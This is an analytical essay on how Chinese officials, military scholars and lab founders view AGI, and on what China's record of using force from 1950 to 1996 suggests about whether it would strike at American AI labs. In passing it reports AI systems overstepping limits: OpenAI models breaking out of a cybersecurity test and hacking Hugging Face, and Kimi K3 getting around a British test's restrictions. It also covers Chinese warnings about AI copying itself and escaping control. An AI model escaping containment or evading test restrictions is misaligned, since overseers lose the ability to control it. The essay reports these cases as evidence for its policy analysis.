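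Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than make existing weapons somewhat better. They concede that many countries once expected too much of cyberwarfare, but say AGI is different because it would react much faster than people and would speed up science itself. In their view, swarms of autonomous weapons would be good at attacking and hard to stop, so the best defence would be to strike first. That would upset the balance between attack and defence and make war more likely. They also expect commanders to overestimate an enemy's AGI, because nobody has practical experience of it.

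Rong and Hu are writing about weapons that already use AGI, and they describe the incentive to strike first as a danger. They do not discuss a preventive attack on a laboratory, so this passage does not prove that China would bomb a data centre, though an American author could easily cite it that way. The article is good evidence for the narrower point that people who teach Chinese commanders can reason from AGI to a first strike without American help. Rong and Hu end by telling readers that guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI is among the first things to work on.

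Rong and Hu may have drawn some of these fears from foreign sources. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, on whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari on machines that manipulate people through language. They also cite an American experiment in which language models playing the leaders of countries launched nuclear attacks. A scenario writer who attributes these fears to Chinese officers isn't projecting, because two military scholars have expressed them in print. But because the article draws on Western books and papers, it does not show that Chinese strategists developed these fears independently.

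It also doesn't show that the military expects AGI soon. In an afterword on the same page, the editor Ye Chaoyang warned that people who think they are 90% of the way to more general AI may find that they have barely passed 10%. The article's translator found no visible follow-up. Military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement, command systems and how to use DeepSeek's models.

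### What Xi and the State Council have asked for

Xi has chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions the leadership hears from an outside expert, Xi gives a speech, and state media publish a summary. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute for information technology, recalled both sessions in a May 2026 *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*. Yu (2026) writes that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China.

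Xi's April 2025 speech is the most authoritative of these texts, and he did not mention AGI in it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he called for advances in basic theory and for an "autonomous and controllable" system of hardware and software. He also told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势 (zhanling xianji, yingde youshi). Jamestown translates this first as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". 先机 means an early opening or a head start, and nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". A reader who already believed that Beijing was seeking a decisive advantage could find confirmation in the first translation but not in the second.

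In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ plan to ministries and local governments. In it, the council promised a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and called for AI models for scientific research, companies built around AI, and AI agents in public administration. Officials could meet the adoption targets with improved versions of existing products, without AGI.

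China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, encourages work on several technologies, including AI agents and embodied AI. It also calls for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), the term that causes most of the confusion.

### One sentence, two meanings

The second half of that term, 人工智能, simply means artificial intelligence. The first half, 通用, can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so the sentence has two readings:

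- China should look for ways to build artificial general intelligence.
- China should look for ways to build general-purpose AI, which can do many jobs, unlike a system designed only to recognise faces.

An official who took the first reading would have to support research with uncertain results, while one who took the second could regard a better version of today's chatbots as a success.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab favours the first reading in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for ChinaTalk. The plan's next sentence calls for general-purpose large models using a different term, 通用大模型, and Qian infers from this that the drafters saw AGI as a separate goal. She accepts that Beijing's use of the older term in 2017 could safely be taken to mean general-purpose AI. Her inference about the plan is reasonable but not conclusive, because the drafters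 could have thought of large models as one ingredient of a general-purpose system.

An earlier document strengthens her case. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, in Jamestown's translation. Researchers in both fields often try to reproduce human and animal abilities, so the city probably meant something like human intelligence. The national plan used very similar wording three years later. But the plan only calls for exploration, and Qian points out that its executive summary does not mention AGI.

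Rong and Hu avoided the problem by giving the Chinese term once and then writing "AGI" in English letters, which their translator takes as a sign that they meant the more ambitious idea. Ye used only the Chinese term in his afterword, to contrast it with specialised AI, and the translator rendered it as "general-purpose AI". So a single newspaper page can contain both meanings.

Some Chinese experts use the term for something in between. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng contrasted people's enthusiasm for AGI with how they talk about superintelligence. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng described AGI as a highly general tool and treated superintelligence as a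 separate matter. Someone who uses the words this way can want AGI as soon as possible and still fear what might follow it.

### The dispute over whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Most Western specialists think that AGI is not a priority for the Chinese government. The translator of Rong and Hu summarises two of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down effort and that the story of a race served the interests of Western companies. Kyle Chan of RAND reached similar conclusions in February 2026, noting that policy documents rarely referred to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he could not see into China's defence sector.

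Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation thinks AGI has become central to Beijing's plans. He argues that spreading AI through the economy and developing more advanced AI are two parts of one strategy, since deployment brings growth and political legitimacy while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreigners. His evidence includes the AI+ plan, a centre for AGI software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Shanghai programme from April 2025, and local competitions. He also points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and two ministries have supported since 2020.

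通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which undermines much of this. For example, Inner Mongolia held a contest in 2023 for applications of 通用人工智能, and more than 120 companies took part. AGI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose AI. Johnson also reads AGI ambitions into Xi's 2018 speech, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. If a document can support his argument whether or not it mentions AGI, it is unclear what would count against it.

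The Beijing institute is better evidence, because its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which no translation could reduce to ordinary industrial software. The Chinese state therefore funds some research aimed at AGI. But a scenario in which Beijing races usually also requires a leadership that has made AGI an urgent goal and concentrated chips and people on reaching it before the Americans. Johnson's documents don't show that. They fit better with Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" means thoroughly convinced.

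### A longer route through the physical world

Qian adds that specialists may have been looking for the wrong kind of AGI project. Many people at American laboratories expect AI to automate programming and research, improve its own successors, and reach AGI quickly through software. Chinese scientists and founders more often describe a loop that includes the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), explains it roughly as follows:

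1. Developers build a model that can handle language and images and make judgements about the physical world.
2. The model learns to predict how the world will respond to an action.
3. A robot or other device carries the action out.
4. The model compares the result with its prediction, learns from the difference and tries again.

The appeal of this loop is partly economic. China has many factories and robots but is short of the best chips, so a theory in which physical experience matters as much as computing power would favour China. The theory also blurs the usual distinction between pursuing AGI and spreading AI through industry. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes city projects whose developers expect data from all human activity to help bring about AGI, which would in turn improve the projects. These developers see putting AI into hospitals and factories as a way of pursuing AGI.

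Some of this thinking may have reached the leadership through Zheng Nanning, the Xi'an Jiaotong University professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. According to Qian, Zheng thinks an AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to what it finds. He later described systems that use the results of their actions to refine their behaviour. His public views don't show exactly what he told the Politburo, but the two probably overlap.

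This theory of intelligence is not exclusive to China, since Google DeepMind also builds models that predict how the physical world behaves. Chinese researchers disagree among themselves. Qian finds that DeepSeek is interested in models that combine text and images but shows no clear interest in robots, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, expects large models to remain the foundation. Chinese laboratories are also automating their own work. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI generated 80% of its newly committed code. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute announced a system that had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that builds better AI, so an analyst who searched only for that term would have missed both.

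If Chinese leaders believe that AGI requires years of physical experience, they might react calmly to news that an American laboratory had automated its research. They could also be wrong, and discover this suddenly. A scenario in which China stays calm for a year and then panics is at least as consistent with Qian's evidence as one in which it races from the start.

### Laboratory leaders and their shortage of chips

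The leaders of Chinese technology companies are far more explicit about AGI than the Chinese government is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang said his company was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Talk of self-improvement has since become more open. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception, at least in his public statements.

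Founders have reasons to exaggerate. Zhang described his loop in an interview shortly before his company went public, and a grand goal attracts investors and engineers. Still, so many founders and scientists have described similar goals over several years that advertising is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Others in Chinese industry disagree. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China should focus on using AI to solve practical problems. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone is more important than the grand story of AGI.

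Chinese laboratories lack the chips to match these ambitions. At a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A training run that kept an American laboratory's chips busy for three months would take two and a half years at a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power. Chinese companies avoid such long runs by training smaller models and finding more efficient methods, but they can't run nearly as many experiments. A scenario in which a Chinese laboratory starts its own rapid software race needs to explain where the chips come from.

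In June 2026 the journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), which has the same publisher as *Qiushi*, printed an unusually frank essay by the Party author Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang wrote that China had not fundamentally escaped its dependence on others for high-end training chips. He also complained that Chinese researchers were used to following paths others had opened, and that the main theoretical breakthroughs in AI had come from the West. He wanted China to stop copying the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity, and to use its factories and its many practical problems to find its own method.

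### Official warnings about losing control

Yang dismissed the idea that AI might become a rival to humanity. He described it as a tool and wrote that people do not really want to build another "mind" independent of humans. He thought that panic about machines replacing people, like blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement. Five months later, the same publisher printed almost the opposite view.

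On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Many American scenarios depend on such an explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until people can no longer keep up. jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, as calling the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers, however, take the phrase 智能爆发 to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article may also express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and its author did not call for slower development.

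China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had already been issuing similar warnings for two years, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains. In September 2024 a framework drawn up under the regulator's guidance said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on its website then mentioned threats to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

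Xi said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". It is less clear which risks he had in mind. Two days later *Qiushi*'s website, 求是网, published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), which expands on his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commentary lists the risks of biased algorithms, people trapped in narrow bubbles of information, misuse of data and wider gaps in development, but does not mention AI escaping human control.

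Within a week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test that July and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The website's next commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), whose title asks who will take the blame if AI gets out of control, took a very different tone. It said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. It blamed lax American policy and insisted that the answer was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI. Blaming Washington was convenient, but the commentary also explained carefully how a capable system could do harm without malice, through single-minded pursuit of a goal. The following month a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test, so the problem no longer looked purely American.

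Graylin and colleagues found little concern about loss of control when they visited Chinese laboratories that same July. Regulators and Party commentators may still worry about a problem that laboratories consider distant. Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Official warnings since then do not seem to have made Beijing willing to slow AI development.

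Xi has used the word "controllable" (可控, kekong) in two senses. When he called in April 2025 for hardware and software that were 自主可控 (zizhu kekong), he wanted technology that foreigners could not cut off. When he called in July 2026 for AI that was 可控, he was talking about safety. A count of how often Chinese leaders call for "controllable" AI would therefore mix worries about AI safety with worries about American sanctions.

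### Censorship, foreign readers and military secrecy

Political editors decide what appears in all of the Party and army publications quoted here. The ideas in them are therefore acceptable to the authorities, though they may have no influence on policy, and other ideas may be missing because they are forbidden. A Chinese general is unlikely to argue in print that the country ought to sabotage an American laboratory, as is an official to argue that Xi had underestimated AGI. But the same publisher carried both Yang's essay and the *Qiushi* warning within five months, which suggests that in 2026 the Party had not imposed one view of how dangerous AI was.

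Scholars can influence the Party's thinking to some extent. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that policy does not all come from Xi and that leading scientists help to frame it, so their statements can give early clues about it. By June 2026, scholars were openly discussing the most extreme possibility, artificial superintelligence. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, listed contributors from a state standards institute and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Others make large claims for AI that don't depend on AGI. The political economist Di Dongsheng wrote that AI would disrupt civilisation at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). A leader who agreed with Di could invest heavily in AI without having a view on when it would match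 human abilities.

Some statements are meant for foreigners. Xi gave his July speech at an international conference, and *Qiushi* published its warning three days before Xi met President Trump, when it might have helped to present China as a responsible partner. But the regulator wrote its frameworks mainly for Chinese companies, Rong and Hu wrote for Chinese soldiers, and People's Daily printed Zeng's interview in Chinese a month before the English version came out. Concern about control appears in statements for both audiences, so it is probably not just diplomacy.

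Military secrecy is harder to get around. The lack of any follow-up to Rong and Hu's article could mean that the military lost interest in AGI, or that its discussion moved into classified channels. Outsiders also see a biased sample. A translator chose the article because it dealt with AGI, but it appeared in a column that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officers usually think.

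### Three beliefs that scenarios run together

The Chinese evidence concerns three separate beliefs about AGI, and it is much stronger for some than for others. American scenarios often assume instead that Beijing has a single fear of AGI.

| Belief | Where the evidence is good | Where it is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is possible and worth pursuing | Founders, leading scientists and state-backed institutes | Top leaders' belief that it is near |
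| People could lose control of advanced AI | Regulators since 2024; Party publications since July 2026 | Willingness to slow down, or to attack a foreign project |
| American AI could dominate China | Dependence on foreign chips; exposure to cyberattack | Fear that American AGI would defeat China's nuclear deterrent or end Party rule |

The most direct recent statement on the third belief comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The Straits Times reports that he wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. Chen runs China's foreign intelligence service, so his opinion would matter in a crisis. But he was writing about hacking by models that already existed, and he called for stronger security at home. Rong and Hu write about an adversary's AGI surprise attack, which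 is closer to the threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, but neither Rong nor Hu holds an office that would decide how to respond.

Each belief also points to a different policy. A government that only believed in AGI would fund research. One that feared losing control of it would write rules for developers and might talk to Washington, as Xi did in November. One that feared American domination would build its own chips and secure its networks, and might consider sabotage if desperate. An author who cites the *Qiushi* warning to explain a Chinese cyberattack on OpenAI is therefore using evidence that China fears losing control to explain an action that usually follows from fear of American domination.

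As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the two fears could combine if Beijing believed that an American laboratory was about to lose control of its system. The *Qiushi* warning makes this somewhat easier to imagine than it was in mid-2026. But for this to lead to sabotage, Chinese leaders would also have to think that the danger was close and that an attack would reduce it, and no Chinese author quoted here makes either claim.

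## China's use of force in past crises as evidence

Chinese leaders have said little about what they would do if the United States gained a decisive advantage through AI. But since 1949 they have often faced rivals that grew stronger or moved closer, and they have sometimes fought, sometimes made threats, and sometimes waited. Scholars of this record mostly agree that China has tended to use force when its leaders feared that their position was getting worse. They disagree about which kinds of decline matter, and it is doubtful that falling behind in AI is one of them.

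### Korea, 1950

In September 1950, American-led United Nations forces landed at Inchon and began driving the North Korean army back up the peninsula. Chinese leaders feared that the United States would destroy a communist neighbour and station troops on China's border. Mao Zedong had told the Politburo in August that an American victory in Korea would threaten China. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) attributes this fear more to traditional concern about the border, and to earlier American support for Mao's Nationalist enemies, than to any worldwide communist strategy.

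The United States had nuclear weapons and controlled the air and sea. China had neither advantage, but it had many soldiers. By late August, American intelligence officers in Tokyo estimated that 246,000 regular Chinese troops were near the Korean border.

Beijing warned Washington repeatedly, through Indian, British and Dutch diplomats and in public. Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, declared that China would not allow anyone to invade a neighbour. In a comment of 6 October, CIA (1950) analysts treated much of his speech as familiar rhetoric and thought the passages about Korea pointed to "less drastic actions" than occupying the North. Six days later the agency and its military and diplomatic counterparts set out their reasoning in CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950). They gave several reasons for China to stay out:

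- a war with the United States would endanger the regime and its domestic programme
- China would lose its chance of a seat at the United Nations
- China would become more dependent on the Soviet Union
- the best military moment had passed
- covert aid would bring most of the benefits at less risk

They concluded that, unless Moscow had decided on a global war, full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950".

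Mao had recently used some of the same arguments. *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov* (1950), sent by the Soviet ambassador to Stalin under the cover name Filippov, relays a message Mao wrote on 2 October. Mao said that his troops were very poorly equipped, and that war with the United States could ruin China's plans for peaceful construction and anger a population that needed peace. He thought it better to be patient and let the Koreans turn to guerrilla warfare. In a Chinese document of the same date, he instead announces that China will send troops, and Rose's account follows that version. In The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*, the historian Alexandre Mansurov says the Russian cables are highly unlikely to be fakes.

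Mao's colleagues were also reluctant. Most of those at a leadership meeting that October thought sending troops was too risky, according to a summary on commonprogram.science (1950), an online archive. Mao replied that their arguments sounded reasonable, but that it would be shameful to stand by. He said that if China abandoned North Korea, the Soviet Union could abandon China. On 8 October, Mao told Stalin that troops might begin crossing in a week (Roshchin, 1950).

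| Date (1950) | In Beijing | On the American side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–6 October | The Party's Central Committee decides to intervene | The CIA says the chance of intervention is still shrinking |
| 8–12 October | Mao gives Stalin a likely date for crossing | The joint estimate calls full intervention "not probable in 1950" |
| 13–15 October | The Politburo agrees to go in without Soviet air cover | General MacArthur tells President Truman there is little chance of large-scale intervention |
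| 24 November | China launches its second offensive | A new estimate finds no sign of a coming offensive |

Mirror-imaging explains only part of this failure. Mao would have recognised the analysts' reasons for China to stay out, and an American who asked what he would do in Mao's place could have reached Mao's own answer of 2 October. The analysts also listed reasons for China to fight, including avoiding a shared frontier with a Western-type democracy, but gave them too little weight. The worse mistakes were to underestimate China's independence and capability. The analysts believed that Moscow would decide whether China fought, and MacArthur's headquarters believed that no Asian army could stand up to American troops. The Atlantic Council describes the failure as an accumulation of misperceptions in Washington, in Tokyo and among intelligence analysts.

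China limited the war in some ways. It called its soldiers volunteers, and Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, proposed that they begin by attacking South Korean troops, whom he expected to beat. In early November the Chinese forces broke off contact for almost three weeks. But then they attacked on a huge scale, and the war lasted until 1953.

### The Soviet border, 1969

By the late 1960s the main threat to China came from the Soviet Union. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) describes how Moscow doubled its infantry divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia and began patrolling the disputed border aggressively. In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Beijing worried that it would also exploit the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. The Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear arsenal, while China had tested its first bomb only in 1964.

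On 2 March 1969, some 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. The Soviets apparently started a larger battle there on 15 March. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of Chinese threats and warnings, Godwin and Miller (2013) suggest that Mao may have wanted to show that Soviet power did not intimidate him, or to prepare the way for better relations with Washington.

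Beijing had kept the attack small and chosen a remote target, but it misjudged the Soviet response. Clashes continued along the border all year. Moscow moved a bomber squadron to Central Asia, where the crews seemed to be practising an attack on China's nuclear facility at Lanzhou. Godwin and Miller do not think Beijing could have foreseen this. The danger eased in September, when Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport and agreed to reopen border talks. Fravel notes that Soviet troops later patrolled less aggressively, even as their numbers grew, so Beijing may have thought the attack had partly worked.

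The ambush of a Soviet border patrol that Mao ordered is the clearest case of China attacking a much stronger nuclear power that was improving its position, so it is hard to argue that Beijing would never dare to provoke a superior opponent. But it was a far more limited attack than bombing Soviet factories or laboratories would have been.

### Vietnam, 1979

In December 1978 Vietnam, by then a Soviet ally, invaded Cambodia, a Chinese ally. Chinese leaders saw a Soviet partner about to dominate Indochina while Soviet troops stood along China's northern border. China was much larger than Vietnam, so the main risk of attacking Vietnam was that the Soviet Union would come to its aid.

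China made clear that it would attack Vietnam but concealed when and where. In February 1979 its army crossed the border along several routes. Beijing announced the attack as a limited punishment and withdrew its troops within about a month. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until 1989. Godwin and Miller doubt that Beijing had expected them to leave, and think the "lesson" was meant for Moscow as much as for Hanoi.

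China thus responded to pressure from a superpower by attacking the superpower's weaker partner. If Beijing came to fear American AI, the closest parallel might be to put pressure on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's best AI chips. Many scenarios about attacks on American data centres leave out this possibility.

### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In 1995 Washington gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, although Beijing had understood that it would refuse. Chinese leaders feared that Taiwan was moving towards formal independence with American support. China could damage the island but not conquer it, and its navy was far weaker than the US Navy. It responded with military exercises in the summer and autumn of 1995 and again in March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election. Its forces fired unarmed missiles into waters near Taiwan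 and, according to Fravel, the March tests effectively blockaded the island's two main ports.

Beijing tried to make sure nobody mistook the exercises for an invasion. On 5 March it announced where the missiles would land, and it used a vice foreign minister's visit to Washington to offer reassurance, but it fired the first missiles the day before he arrived. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, one more than Beijing had expected.

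Lee Teng-hui won Taiwan's 1996 presidential election after China held military exercises near the island. Johnston (1998), in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992*, reports that many Chinese internal reviews found that the exercises had increased support for Lee and alarmed China's neighbours. Some analysts thought the only benefit was that future Chinese threats would be more credible. Scenario writers tend to assume that Beijing learns from its rivals' technology, but it may also have learned from its own failed attempts at coercion.

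### Restraint and catching up

China was the target in the nearest historical parallel to an attack on an AI programme. Declassified American records show that in July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China from getting the bomb, and that he showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike. China tested its bomb a month later. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders left Beijing that October because they feared a surprise attack during the border talks.

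Neither superpower attacked. Both were far ahead of China, which fits the finding in RAND's study of preventive attack that the leading country may be more tempted to strike. A Chinese strategist might conclude from this history that a country can start years behind, live with threats and still build the weapon it needs. China has never attacked a rival's nuclear programme. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, 12 years after its border war with China, and more in 1998, but Beijing relied on its own larger arsenal.

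Beijing also avoided a military response in two later crises with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese people did not believe it. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. Godwin and Miller attribute the collision to aggressive flying rather than deliberate ramming. China held the American crew for 11 days and released them after Washington expressed regret. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, notes that both incidents led to major pullbacks from official talks.

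The two incidents show that Beijing can be furious without using force, even when Chinese people have died. But neither changed the balance of power, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it expected to fall permanently behind.

Past crises suggest that communication may fail when it is most needed. During the crisis over a Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect him. Kimmel warns that a hotline could fail in the same way during an AI incident. Similarly, after the fighting on Zhenbao in March 1969, a Chinese operator refused to put through a call from Kosygin.

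China does sometimes answer when American officials call. War on the Rocks' *Don't Call It a Gray Zone* recounts how General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 to assure him that the United States did not intend to start a war. But if a scenario has one phone call clear up a misunderstanding about an American laboratory, its author should explain why China would answer, whether on the old line or on a new channel for AI incidents.

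### The theory of closing windows

Many scholars explain China's wars by how its leaders expect their position to change. Christensen, in *Windows and War*, argues that Beijing is most likely to use force when it sees an opportunity closing or a vulnerability opening. Even if fighting looks unattractive, leaders choose it when they expect to be in a worse position later. *What Will Drive China to War?* attributes a similar view to most scholars of the subject, who find that China attacks when it fears that its enemies are closing in, rather than when it is confident about the future.

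Mao reasoned this way in July 1954, when the United States and Taiwan were discussing a defence treaty. He told the Politburo that China had to find ways to "destroy the possibility" of their signing it, and complained that China was already about six months behind. In September, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island that Taiwan's government held just off the Chinese coast. The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty in December. President Eisenhower had not wanted one at first, and Godwin and Miller think China's military pressure helped bring it about.

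Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a narrower version of the theory on China's territorial disputes. He measured a country's bargaining power by how much of the disputed land it held and how well it could project military force over the whole area. Of China's 23 disputes since 1949, Beijing had used force in six, a total of 16 times, and offered concessions in 17. It usually used force when it held little of the land, or when a strong opponent was improving its position. China seized less than 3% of the territory it contested, and it often compromised with weaker neighbours it could easily have defeated.

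Fravel explains in a footnote that Christensen's argument concerns China's overall position, whereas his own concerns its bargaining power in a particular dispute. An American breakthrough in AI would worsen China's overall position, so on Christensen's account it might provoke an attack. Fravel's evidence would apply only if the breakthrough weakened China's bargaining power in an existing dispute, for instance by making Taiwan much easier to defend.

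The broader theory explains more of the wars, but the narrower one rests on more systematic comparison, so the four crises don't settle which is right. Vietnam in 1979 supports the broader theory because China was worried about Soviet encirclement. Fravel leaves that war out of his set of territorial disputes because China was not fighting over territory, and Korea is also outside the set. He admits that declining bargaining power fails to explain China's attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the early 1980s, when Beijing wanted to keep up the pressure on Hanoi and oppose Soviet influence.

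The evidence for the theory also leaves out cases in which China's position worsened and it did not use force. Suppose China had used force ten times, nine of them after a turn for the worse. That would look like strong support, but if China had experienced 45 such turns, it would have responded with force to only one in five. These figures are invented, and nobody has a complete list of the moments when Chinese leaders felt their position slipping. Johnston makes the same criticism of an earlier study that considered only crises in which China used force.

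Fravel's comparison of all 23 disputes partly avoids this problem, and it includes cases in which China did not act. In the 1950s, South Vietnam strengthened its hold on part of the Paracel Islands, and China, which lacked the navy to respond, did nothing. In January 1974, after South Vietnam and the Philippines had occupied islands further south and foreign companies had begun looking for oil, China took the rest of the Paracels. China therefore needed a usable means of responding as well as a growing fear of decline.

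*China's Closing Window* (2025), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, applies the theory to the present. It warns that shrinking options and accelerating timelines could push Beijing into reckless escalation, though deterrence and ways out of a crisis could prevent it. Whether Chinese leaders see a closing window in AI probably depends on whether they focus on the gap in computing power or on China's strengths in energy and industry.

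### Warnings and the count of disputes

Allen Whiting, a former State Department official, studied eight cases of Chinese military action between 1950 and 1996. The Wilson Quarterly's *China's Rap Sheet* summarises five features that he found in them. Chinese leaders

- exaggerated the threat to China
- were willing to take on a superior enemy
- managed risks carefully
- gave early warning
- tried to seize the initiative

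Whiting (2001), in *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan*, concludes that by balancing risk taking with risk management, China avoided both defeat and escalation by its opponents. The claim about escalation is hard to reconcile with the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, or with the two carrier groups the United States deployed in the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis.

Godwin and Miller agree with Whiting about warnings and describe how Beijing escalates them. It begins with official protests and press commentary, then moves up to statements by leaders. The threats become more explicit, and visible troop movements usually accompany them. The troops are there both to deter the enemy and to attack if deterrence fails. Because they serve both purposes, China could warn Vietnam in 1979 and still surprise it. The Zhenbao ambush may be the only major case without a clear warning.

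China often says in its warnings that it is acting in self-defence, and its leaders may well believe this. Scobell, who studied Chinese military action at home and abroad, calls this belief a "Cult of Defense" that lets leaders rationalise any military deployment as defensive. A scenario in which Beijing announces that it is sabotaging an American project to win the AI race therefore misstates how Chinese leaders would justify the sabotage. They would more likely say, and perhaps think, that they were protecting China from American hegemony.

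Johnston, whose study of Ming strategy challenged the idea of a uniquely peaceful Chinese tradition, analysed a database of militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Between 1949 and 1992, China took part in more of these disputes than any major power except the United States. On a five-point scale from no military response to war, its actions were more hostile than the major-power average, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.012). American actions were less hostile than average. In the early 1990s, China's rate fell to 0.3 new disputes a year, the lowest of the major powers, though this figure is based on very few cases.

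Johnston warns that a dispute-prone country is not necessarily aggressive, because the count includes disputes that other countries started. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* revises more than 72% of the entries in a later version of the database he used and proposes removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. These changes are a reason not to make much of small differences in dispute counts, though they do not show that Johnston was wrong about China.

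An author could cite Johnston's hostility scores to support a belligerent China or Fravel's 17 concessions to support a cautious one. The two findings are compatible because Johnston counts confrontations that had already become military, while Fravel starts with every territorial dispute, including the many that never did. China may avoid military confrontation in most disputes but use relatively high levels of force when a confrontation begins.

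### Applying the record to AI

A lead in AI differs from most of these threats because it has no location near China. Godwin and Miller explain that in Korea, Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait, Chinese strategists believed China had more at stake than the United States because the fighting was on or near China's borders. They could hope Washington would decide that a major war was not worth it. An attack on a laboratory in California would reverse that advantage. None of the four crises involved a Chinese attack on the American homeland, and the record gives very little support to scenarios in which missiles hit American data centres in peacetime.

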